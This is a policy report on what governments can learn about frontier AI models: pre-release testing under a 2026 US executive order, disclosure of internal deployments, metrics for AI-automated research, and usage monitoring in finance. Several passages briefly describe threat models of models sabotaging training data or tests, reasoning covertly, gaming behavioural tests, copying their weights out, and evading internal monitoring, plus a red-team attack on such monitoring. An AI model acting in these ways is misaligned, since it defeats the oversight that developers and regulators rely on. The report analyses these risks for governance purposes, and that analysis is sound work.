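If a developer refuses early access, testers can still buy an ordinary account after release, but they will be testing the model with its safeguards on, after customers have started using it. Even this was impossible for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic sold it only to approved partners. Independent testing is therefore hardest for models with restricted access, and developers often restrict access because a model has dangerous abilities.

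### Executive Order 14409

The American system for testing models before release comes from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works in four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the decision.
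3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify.

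According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts of the executive order gave the government 90 days, and the cut to 30 was a compromise with officials who opposed regulation. Thirty days is long enough to run an existing test, but not to build a replacement if a new model makes the existing tests too easy. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

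The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, which the White House finalized in August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the official who confirmed on 3 August that it was final would not describe its contents. The White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which the British dispute shows is important.

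In early December, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the White House said that the companies that had signed a voluntary accord would hire external auditors by the end of 2026. It also said that an independent committee would meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the companies were keeping to the accord. The auditors might see more than a government tester does in 30 days, but the companies will choose and pay them.

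### Secrecy and published criteria

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on the test's tasks, which would make the score much less informative. AISI also withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks.

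These reasons for secrecy apply to the contents of the tests, but the administration has kept much more than that secret. De Mooy (2026) points to export controls in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Under those controls, the government published thresholds for encryption strength and computer performance but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how officials would examine their products. She argues that AI developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face review.

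She would also set a deadline for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a legal power to stop it. She cites GPT-5.6, which had a two-week restricted release with no public rule on when that period began or what could extend it. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

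Hickok is more concerned about who can check the government. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office any role. Even developers may not learn how their own models scored if their staff lack security clearance. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework. This gives smaller companies a particular reason to object, because they have to guess at rules that a large company may already know and can plan a release around.

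Publication also has risks. Developers could design a model to stay just below a published threshold, as they can with compute. And if officials announced that they had restricted a model for its hacking ability, thieves would learn which model was worth stealing. To address the first risk, De Mooy suggests treating any threshold as a first screen, followed by capability tests, and updating it regularly. The second risk is a reason to delay some announcements, but not to withhold the general criteria or the yearly totals.

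The secrecy also deprives everyone outside the US government of a source of evidence. The NSA may have better results on cyber capabilities than anyone else, but the European AI Office can't rely on results it has never seen. The civilian testing centre might have filled part of the gap, but within days of the order the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". If government tests are secret, the public still has to rely on that kind of faith, but in officials instead of companies.

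### Grading the three capability items

These grades are based on the same assumptions as the compute grades, plus two more: that the developer signed the EU's Code of Practice, and that AISI has tested the model and published results, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Item | European AI Office | California | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Checked by an outsider through access the developer granted | Checked by an outsider through access the developer granted | Both can read AISI's published results, though these may cover only cyberattack |
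| Elicitation effort | Reported by the developer only | Not available | The developer describes it in the Model Report, while California requires only a summary of the risk assessment |
| Results on the latest version | Not available | Not available | Both AISI's test and the Model Report describe the model before release |

The top grade in the first row depends on AISI having tested the model. Without that testing, both supervisors would have to rely on the developer's own account, and California would get only a summary. Splitting the row by field would probably give biology a lower grade than cyberattack for GPT-6.2 Astra, since Zero Energy tested only cyberattack.

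AISI's openness about its own tools and budget doesn't raise the grade for the second item, because that item concerns the effort behind the developer's scores. To assess that effort, someone would have to inspect the developer's test records, which evaluators placed inside the company might be able to do.

The AI Office could fill the third gap without anyone's consent by buying ordinary access to the released product and repeating a few tests whenever the developer announced a change. That evidence would be independent, but it would cover only how the model performs with its safeguards on. To test the model without them, the Office would have to use its power to order access.

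## Finding out how models are used inside the company

By the time outside testers see a frontier model, the developer's own staff may have been using it for weeks. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, available inside the company on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own publications for both dates. A supervisor who relied on announcements would have started asking questions only six weeks after the model became available internally.

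### Why internal use leaves few signals

Customers complain about a released model, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. This produces information that the developer doesn't fully control. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces none of this information. Government supervisors therefore learn about internal use mainly from the company, or from an employee who decides to speak up.

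The length of the internal period varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. For GPT-5, the published record shows only that one group of outside testers had access for three weeks before release, and staff may have had it for longer. Delaney and colleagues think the period has become shorter but say its exact length is often unknown.

Some models may never reach the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help their competitors too.

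The definition of internal use also affects what a developer has to list. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively within the company, which would leave out a public model that staff have allowed to change the company's code. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. That definition suits a supervisor better, because much of the danger depends on what the model can access.

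### How internal models differ from released ones

Models inside a company can differ from the public product in three ways that matter for risk.

| | Released product | Model inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The version the developer chose to sell | Often the company's most capable model, weeks or months before release |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, content filters and usage limits | Sometimes a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has built to comply with any request |
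| Permissions | Access through a metered interface, with logging | Sometimes the power to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems |

Developers have good reasons for these differences. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people write virology protocols, because refusals would have hidden its full ability. An AI company would also have little use for a research assistant that couldn't run code.

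But the same features make accidents and misuse more serious. A model that helps train its successor could corrupt the training data or the tests, either through its own misbehaviour or because an employee told it to. It could also help someone copy the model's weights out of the company. A test of the released product, with its filters on and no access to the company's systems, provides little evidence about these risks.

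### What the laws require on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use directly, in nearly identical terms. Large developers must publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review whether their safeguards are adequate before they release a model or "use it extensively internally".

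Neither law defines "extensively". Twenty researchers might use a model all day for a month, or 2,000 employees might try it once. A company could argue that neither case counts, and that would be hard to refute from the text of the laws.

Both laws also require developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", as Delaney and colleagues quote the wording, which is looser than the quarterly schedule Kwon and Casper describe. Even on a strict three-month schedule, a model's whole internal period could fall between two summaries. If a developer had sent a summary on 23 February 2026, the next would have been due around 23 May, more than six weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

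Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must provide more detail, but mostly in connection with a model's release. In the Model Report, they must describe their security measures and how they have used and expect to use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also requires them to assess the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and to protect against insider threats and models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

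The AI Office should learn something about a model's internal history when the company prepares to sell it. If the company keeps a model for internal use, the office may receive only the company's general Safety and Security Framework.

### Three gaps, and what has changed since January 2026

Kwon and Casper compared these laws with a proposed federal one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing models, and supervisors' lack of independent information.

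| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | When must developers reassess or report? | What do officials receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, but lawyers dispute how far | When a model changes materially, in the provider's judgement | The general Framework, and a Model Report if the model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes, with "extensive" use undefined | Yearly review of the framework; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Summaries, without the test data |
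| RAISE Act | Yes, for models with a link to New York, with "extensive" use undefined | The same as SB 53 | Summaries, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | In part: its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the company | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, training data and weights on request |

The scope of the EU's rules is the hardest to settle. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through an explanatory note to the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Giving a model tools and access to company servers would usually meet that condition. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon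 and Casper argue that the exemption doesn't cover using AI to speed up commercial development.

Their argument may conflict with their belief that the AI Office won't receive the detailed Model Report for internal models. If connecting a model to the company's own systems counts as placing it on the market, it should also trigger that report. Delaney and colleagues are more cautious and conclude only that the EU rules "arguably" address internal use. The lawyers' dispute over the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 also depends on whether the rules address internal use.

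The second gap concerns models that change gradually. Staff may keep training an internal model on company data, give it new tools or connect it to other models, without a release to prompt a new assessment. The EU Code lists new tools and extra computing power for generating answers as possible reasons to update a report, but the provider decides whether a change is material. The American laws let companies write their own criteria for which changes require new disclosures.

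Suppose a company treats any improvement below 5% as immaterial, and its model improves by 2% a week. After 13 weeks the model would be about 29% better (1.02¹³ ≈ 1.29), yet no week's improvement would have triggered a report. A supervisor could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each version with the last one they reported, not the previous week's.

The third gap is circular. To decide whether a law covers a model, a supervisor needs to know its training compute, abilities and uses, but the power to demand that information may apply only once the law covers the model. Kwon and Casper apply this argument to companies as well as models, but it is less convincing for companies, because so few can afford to train a frontier model that a supervisor could name most of them. New York's register also helps identify them. But a supervisor who knows that a company exists still won't know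 which models its staff are using.

The EU has done the most to close this gap, through early notifications and enforceable requests for documents. Both would be less useful for a model that a company never intended to sell, because the company could argue that the Act doesn't apply.

In the United States, most of the January analysis still held in early December. New York's duties on internal use had not yet begun, and the federal bill had not become law. A newer bill, the Frontier Act, would make larger developers publish quarterly risk assessments on internal deployment, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. California's summaries, by contrast, are not public.

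### Two proposals for what developers should disclose

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the think tank IAPS in April 2026, designed a report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. They consider the means, motive and opportunity to do harm, both for models that misbehave by themselves and for employees who misuse models.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
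| The model misbehaves | Skill at AI research and software engineering; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour in "honeypot" tests, which tempt it to misbehave; logs of past misbehaviour | Its permissions, and how well monitoring works |
| An employee misuses the model | How much more help it gives than public models | Staff vetting and records of security violations | Number of people with each level of access |

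In this scheme, harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a company can argue that a model is safe by showing that one is missing. Mythos Preview clearly had the means to carry out a cyberattack, so Anthropic would have had to show that the model lacked either motive or opportunity. Evidence about motive comes largely from behavioural tests, which are less reliable if the model recognises them. Evidence about opportunity is easier to check, because an inspector can read the model's permissions and try to get past the monitoring.

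They would require a new report whenever staff start using a substantially more capable or riskier model. Under this rule, the company would have had to report on Mythos Preview in February, regardless of the date of the last quarterly summary. Details about defences against insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing them could help an employee with bad intentions.

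Charnock and colleagues divide the information into four categories instead.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relationship to released models; scores on tests of AI research; share of the company's internal computing for answers that goes to these models |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
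| Safety mitigations | Monitoring methods; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misbehaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; number of employees with access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

The first proposal is better for judging whether a particular model is safe, because it connects each piece of evidence to a way that harm could happen. The second is easier to standardize, and its figures would be easier to compare across companies and over time. For example, a company might report that experts reviewed 90% of changes to its training process in March and 60% in June.

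A supervisor using either paper would still have to ask which models staff are using and when they started using them. Delaney and colleagues say that reports can generally cover just the most capable or highest-risk internal model. That keeps reports short but lets the company choose which model to describe. Charnock and colleagues ask how internal models relate to public ones, but their examples don't include a complete list of models with start dates.

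Under either proposal, officials would not have to take the developer's word for everything. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. His work shows that an outsider can check internal safeguards if the company gives them access, and that a company's own account of its monitoring may leave out flaws it doesn't know about.

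### Measuring how much research AI does

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If models take over most of this work, capabilities may advance faster than supervisors can test them, and fewer people may understand how a new model was built. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that leading laboratories made separate disclosures about the practice in one week of September 2026.

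Anthropic's disclosure that month included an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. According to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

At that average pace of about four percentage points a month, a figure would be roughly 12 points out of date after one quarter, and an annual review could miss the change altogether.

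The 26% is also only one of several possible measures of how much AI contributes. Kwon and Casper cite an earlier statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Charnock and colleagues cite a fourfold average gain in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview. All three figures could be accurate, because a model can write most of the code while people decide what to build. The worked list therefore includes a request for a definition along with the percentage.

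The Claude models used to rate Claude's work might also overstate its role if they attributed people's decisions to it, or understate its role if they had too little information about the work. To check, a supervisor could have human experts rate a random sample of projects from the company's records. With 200 projects and a result near 26%, the sampling error would be about six percentage points either way. This check would still depend on the company to provide complete records, but not on its models' ratings.

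*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) reports on a disclosure framework proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, to give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation set out a detailed scheme in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. The scheme would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It borrows from the rules for companies listed on US stock markets, which file quarterly reports and shorter notices when something important happens.

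| Part of the August blueprint | What developers would report |
|---|---|
| Quarterly filing | Measures of how far AI has taken over research and development, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work |
| Material-change filing | A major shift in automation, within four business days of discovering it |
| Human review | The share of AI outputs that a person examines, and whether people have the time, information and power to intervene |
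| Supplementary estimates | Figures the developer has to estimate itself, such as how many hours of researchers' work the models replaced |

The blueprint prioritizes auditable measures over estimates, so a figure like Anthropic's 26% would probably only supplement them. Compute shares have weaknesses too, since a model might make an important discovery with little compute or use a lot and produce nothing useful. The company would also have to label each job as autonomous or human-led, and an auditor would need to check the labels as well as the total.

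The four-day notice could make a large difference. If Anthropic had judged on 24 February that Mythos Preview was causing a material shift in its research, it would have had to file by 2 March, five weeks before the public announcement.

Some proposals would go beyond reporting. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in September, a coalition of organisations asked the US Senate for more examination of models before internal and external use. On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

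Supervisors could enforce such a wait only if they knew when it began. A 60-day wait that started with the first internal use of Mythos Preview would have lasted until 25 April. A developer could end the wait early by reporting an earlier start date, and an outsider without access to its logs would be unlikely to notice.

OpenAI prefers technical standards that are optional for each government. Its September proposal includes triggers for an immediate human review and shared measures of progress in automated AI research, but no licensing or compulsory checks before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Shared measures would make the companies' figures easier to compare, even if governments disagreed about what to do with them.

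### Trade secrets and competition

Companies have reasonable objections to disclosing all this information. The share of compute that goes to internal models could reveal a developer's research strategy, and details of related models could alert rivals to a new training run months before release. A list of the models' tasks might show competitors a use they hadn't thought of. Descriptions of monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it.

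Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators, or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. Information about related models could become public after a short delay. To limit the burden of testing, they suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Confidential filing addresses most of the concern about rivals seeing the information, provided officials can keep the documents secure.

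Confidentiality also keeps one company's disclosure from putting pressure on the others. If a company announced that it was moving much of its compute to automated research, others might feel they had to do the same, which would speed up the activity that supervisors wanted to watch. Anthropic published its index, which suggests that it considers a single overall percentage safe to share, but it might not publish the breakdown by project.

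A company's reputation with regulators is harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues concede that regulators may dislike what they learn, however few people see the report. A company that lets its models work for days without review therefore has a reason to be vague. The August blueprint is meant to reduce this incentive by penalizing developers for knowingly false statements but not for a truthful disclosure alone. But regulators could still tighten a company's reporting duties because of what it disclosed, so some incentive to be vague would remain.

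It is also unclear whether automated research is dangerous enough to justify new rules. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how much it would speed up AI development or create severe risks. So they favour policies that would have few downsides if the danger proved small and wouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Their recommendations cover seven areas, the first of which is greater visibility for government.

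A modest reporting duty fits both conditions better than a voluntary scheme. Under a voluntary scheme, the most open company gives its rivals information and attracts criticism while the others wait. If every large developer has to file the same figures, openness is no longer a disadvantage. The figures would also help settle whether automation is speeding up research or whether progress stalls when people are less involved.

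### Grading the three internal-use items

These grades are based on the earlier assumptions and on one more, that the developer publishes an estimate of AI's share of its research, as Anthropic does. For a developer that publishes no such estimate, the third item would also be "not available".

| Item | European AI Office | California | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models running | Not available | Not available | Neither receives a full list with start dates as a matter of course |
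| Permissions | Not available | Not available | General descriptions of use and safeguards don't show what each model can do without approval |
| Share of research done by AI | Reported by the developer only | Reported by the developer only | Both can read the published figure, but no outsider has checked the ratings |

The AI Office gets more information than California about a released model's internal history, but both receive the same grades because the items cover every model in use, including unreleased ones. The Office could formally request a list of models and permissions, although a developer might dispute whether the Act covers models it has never sold. California has no comparable power.

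During METR's three weeks inside Anthropic, Rein tested part of the monitoring but did not produce an inventory of permissions, so the second item's grade stays the same. Evaluators with the "employee-like access" that Amodei proposes could compare a developer's list with its access-control records, which would raise the first two items to "checked by an outsider through access the developer granted".

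Independent evidence would be much harder to get. SB 53 gives whistleblower protection to employees who work on critical safety risks, and requires large developers to let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. An employee might reveal that an unreported model exists, but a government supervisor can't rely on such disclosures for regular assessments, because making one could put the employee's career at risk.

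## Finding out who uses released models and for what

Once a developer releases a model, other organisations also have evidence about it. Cloud providers know how heavily their customers use it, businesses know which tasks they have given it, and a hospital or court may learn of the consequences. A supervisor can approach many of these organisations without the developer's help, but each has only some of the evidence.

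### Three kinds of deployment data

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide this evidence into three kinds.

| Kind of data | Question it answers | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Which organisations build on the model, and in which sectors? | Developers and cloud hosts; statistics offices that survey businesses |
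| Application use | What do people do with the products? | Businesses that build the products; hosts, in part |
| Effects | What happened as a result? | Affected people and organisations, researchers, statistics offices |

Who holds the usage data also depends on how the model reaches its users. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, runs it and provides the application, so it has most of the usage data. Duolingo built Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo knows what its learners are doing, while OpenAI processes the requests but is expected by its customers to keep those requests private. Mistral's Large model runs on Microsoft's servers, so a supervisor might need to ask Microsoft how the model is used.

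The use of models with published weights is harder to track. If a company runs one on rented servers, the cloud provider at least knows that the company is a customer. If the company uses its own hardware, there may be no outside record.

Data on effects are the most scattered. A rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system screened the application, and the employer may not know which model the screening software uses. Neither could then report the case to a regulator as a problem with a particular model.

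### Why user counts reveal little about risk

The number of people who use a model is a poor measure of how much harm it could do. If 10,000 employees at one bank use a model to summarise meetings, and 20 at another use it to approve payments automatically, a fault in the model could do far more damage at the second bank. A supervisor needs to know what the model decides, whether a person can stop it, and how long the bank could manage without it.

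User counts work better for social media than for AI models, because the harm from social media often grows with the audience. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. A similar threshold would have missed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed central banks around the world. About 40 organisations had access to it in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026).

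Counts are still useful for deciding what to investigate. A sudden rise in requests from water companies would be a good reason to ask what the companies were using the model for.

### What financial authorities know

Finance is the best documented sector because its supervisors already have the right to question banks and insurers. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, covers 628 organisations surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026: 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other authorities.

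Only 24% of the authorities collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Even fewer collected the data they would need to judge specific dangers.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on third parties, and concentration | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
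| Market movements that AI makes more alike | 5% | 37% | 57% |

Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* linked these results to Mythos Preview, but the authorities had answered before Anthropic announced the model, and some may have changed their plans since.

The 24% figure is weak evidence about American supervisors, because only two of the 130 authorities in the sample operated in North America and 61% came from emerging and developing economies. Participation was also voluntary, so if authorities with an interest in AI were more likely to answer, the true share that collects data could be even lower.

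Financial firms don't always have the answers either. Of 263 firms that answered a question about bias, 65% did not check their AI models for bias or discrimination, so they would have no record to give a supervisor who asked how often those models treated customers unfairly.

### How many firms depend on the same supplier

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 69% (423 of 615) of respondents to its question on foundation models used OpenAI's. The respondents included AI vendors and authorities as well as financial firms. Among financial firms alone, 76% used OpenAI's models, followed by Google's (57%) and Anthropic's (35%). Five providers accounted for more than 80% of the models that respondents used.

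These figures show whether firms use a provider, not how much they depend on it. A bank where one team was trying out ChatGPT counts the same as a bank that couldn't process claims without it. Firms that used any provider named almost three on average, but a second contract only gives a firm an alternative if it has tested its systems with the other model and can switch quickly.

A supervisor can also underestimate how much a bank depends on one model. The bank may buy fraud detection, customer support and coding tools from three vendors that all build on the same model. Its list of suppliers would look diverse even though one outage could stop all three tools. To find this dependence, the supervisor has to ask the vendors which models they use.

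Shared dependence on a model makes simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose ten banks each use a model that fails on one day in 100. If the models fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero. If the banks share one model and it fails for all of them at once, the chance is one in 100. The average number of failures is the same, but simultaneous failures are far more dangerous to the financial system because banks can't help one another when all of them are in trouble.

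A failure could spread in several ways:

- **Outage.** Customers who lose one supplier may overload another. If the first handled 60% of all requests and the second 25%, moving everyone across would raise the second's workload 3.4-fold.
- **Shared error.** A faulty update could make many banks misjudge the same borrowers or sell the same assets, while every system appeared to be working.
- **Security flaw.** An attacker who found a weakness in widely used software could exploit it at many firms before they had time to fix it.
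- **Financial losses.** AI companies and cloud providers increasingly invest in one another, so a loss at one could weaken others, even if their technology still worked.

Having several AI suppliers reduces the danger of an outage but gives a bank more connections to secure and more companies to monitor. For some uses, being able to continue by hand for a few days may be worth more than a second supplier.

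### Central banks and Mythos Preview

Financial supervisors could find out little about Mythos Preview, even though the model worried them. In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury summoned the heads of the largest American banks to warn them of the model's ability to find weaknesses in software. The Federal Reserve then went without access to the model for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), which carried a CNBC report. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and in July it was still unclear whether the central bank had gained access.

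JPMorgan Chase was among the organisations that could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, so it may have had better evidence than its supervisor about the weaknesses the model could find. The supervisor could ask the bank for its findings, but they would mostly concern that bank's systems.

Authorities outside the United States had even less information. In April the Financial Stability Board (FSB) began collecting information from its members to share among them. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said the aim was for everyone to work with "the right information", according to Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*. Sharing can spread knowledge quickly, but it can't confirm a company's account if every member heard it from that company.

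In May, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board at the request of its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. The Financial Times report, carried by the Irish Times, cited two people familiar with the plan, and both organisations declined to comment. Anthropic had also agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely. Reuters journalist Seers later reported that the US administration had at one point restricted access to American nationals.

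A briefing was a weak substitute for testing the model. A central bank could learn from it what Anthropic had found, including which kinds of software were vulnerable, but not whether the country's own payment system had the same weaknesses. In the worked assessment, evidence from a briefing alone would belong in the class "reported by the developer only".

On 31 August, Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned that cyber risk was the most immediate concern from frontier models, because AI could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, he wanted firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" and to be able to rebuild critical systems from empty machines.

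The letter also described a financial risk that a supervisor who tracked only outages would miss. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), the letter raised the concern that investments between AI companies and large cloud providers could spread a shock across markets and countries. Borrowing by investors could make the fall in prices worse.

Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models and financial firms to strengthen their defences and ability to recover (FSB, 2026). These measures would reduce the damage from an attack even if supervisors never learned exactly what a model could do, but they would not produce a list of which banks depend on which model.

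The FSB's separate guidance on adopting AI doesn't fill that gap either. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the June draft was not meant to address risks from frontier models, although some of its practices would help. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the final version, published on 15 October, contains 12 practices for financial institutions, including regularly assessing how important and risky each use of AI is. Those assessments could give supervisors useful records to request. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the FSB expects to keep working on AI adoption next year.

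### What developers publish about usage and misuse

Developers have far more usage data than any survey could collect, and some publish summaries. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, tracks how people use its Claude models. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the index showed that the share of use in which people hand the model a task to complete rose from 27% to 39% in eight months.

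The Centre compared this rise with its own finding that 60% of vendors specialising in finance offered products that could act without a person's prior approval. The two figures are compatible, but Anthropic's describes how its customers behave, while the Centre's describes what vendors' most autonomous products allow. Only about a third of the financial firms in the survey used Anthropic's models, so its data can't represent the whole sector. The index is also not independent evidence, even when an outside study quotes it.

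Reports on misuse are harder to interpret. Some companies scan conversations to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers, as Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of such cases. These can show a supervisor what attackers are trying to do, which a capability test can't. But the number of cases depends on the search as well as on the amount of misuse:

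Detected cases = actual cases × share of traffic examined × chance of recognising a case

Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse in a quarter. A developer that examines 20% of traffic and recognises half of the cases in it will detect 100. If it examines 40% in the next quarter, it will detect 200, even though the amount of misuse hasn't changed. A careful developer can therefore look worse than a careless one. Penalising companies for high numbers would give them a reason to search less.

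A supervisor could estimate how often a developer detects misuse by having authorised testers imitate it through ordinary accounts. If the developer caught 15 of 50 attempts, the estimated detection rate for that kind of misuse would be 30%. Real attackers may hide better than the testers, so the true rate could be lower.

Even perfect detection would cover only the developer's own service. An attacker whose account is closed can move to a model with published weights. The developer would then record a success while the attacks continued elsewhere.

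### Connecting use to harm

Stein and colleagues want governments to connect the three kinds of data, because each is hard to interpret alone. Suppose hospitals report 40 cases in which an AI system suggested a dangerous dose. The error rate would be one in 1,000 if doctors had asked it for 40,000 doses, but one in a million if they had asked for 40 million. Governments would need figures on use, as well as the incident reports, to know the rate.

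They would begin by requesting a few specific figures.

| Figure | What it could reveal | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Requests by industry | Heavy reliance in a critical sector | May show rivals where demand is unmet |
| Requests by region | Whether AI use goes together with economic changes | The same commercial concern |
| Minutes of downtime a month | How often dependent services lose access | Competition already encourages reliability |
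| Purpose of requests, such as screening job applicants | Which uses need attention first | May reveal business opportunities |

Regulators in other fields already monitor products and services in use. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-wide data on medicines with doctors' observations, and can require new warnings or withdraw a product. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority monitors whether payment services are running. But sorting a general-purpose model's uses into meaningful categories would take much more work because, unlike a medicine, the model has no approved purpose or known dose.

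Governments could ask companies for the data or require them to provide it. Voluntary sharing is quicker to arrange and easier to change, but a legal duty would also cover companies that preferred not to take part. One model for such a duty is Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys.

Someone also has to pay for the monitoring. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor if companies have no incentive to do it well. A supervisor could start cheaply by collecting a few figures from the largest hosts, then stop collecting any figure that never affected a decision.

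### Privacy and aggregated data

The strongest objection to usage monitoring is privacy. People tell AI systems about their health, their work and their political opinions. Stein and Dunlop warn that letting governments scan these conversations would limit political freedom, especially as governments become more authoritarian. Even a well-intentioned programme would collect private information that a later government could misuse or a thief could steal.

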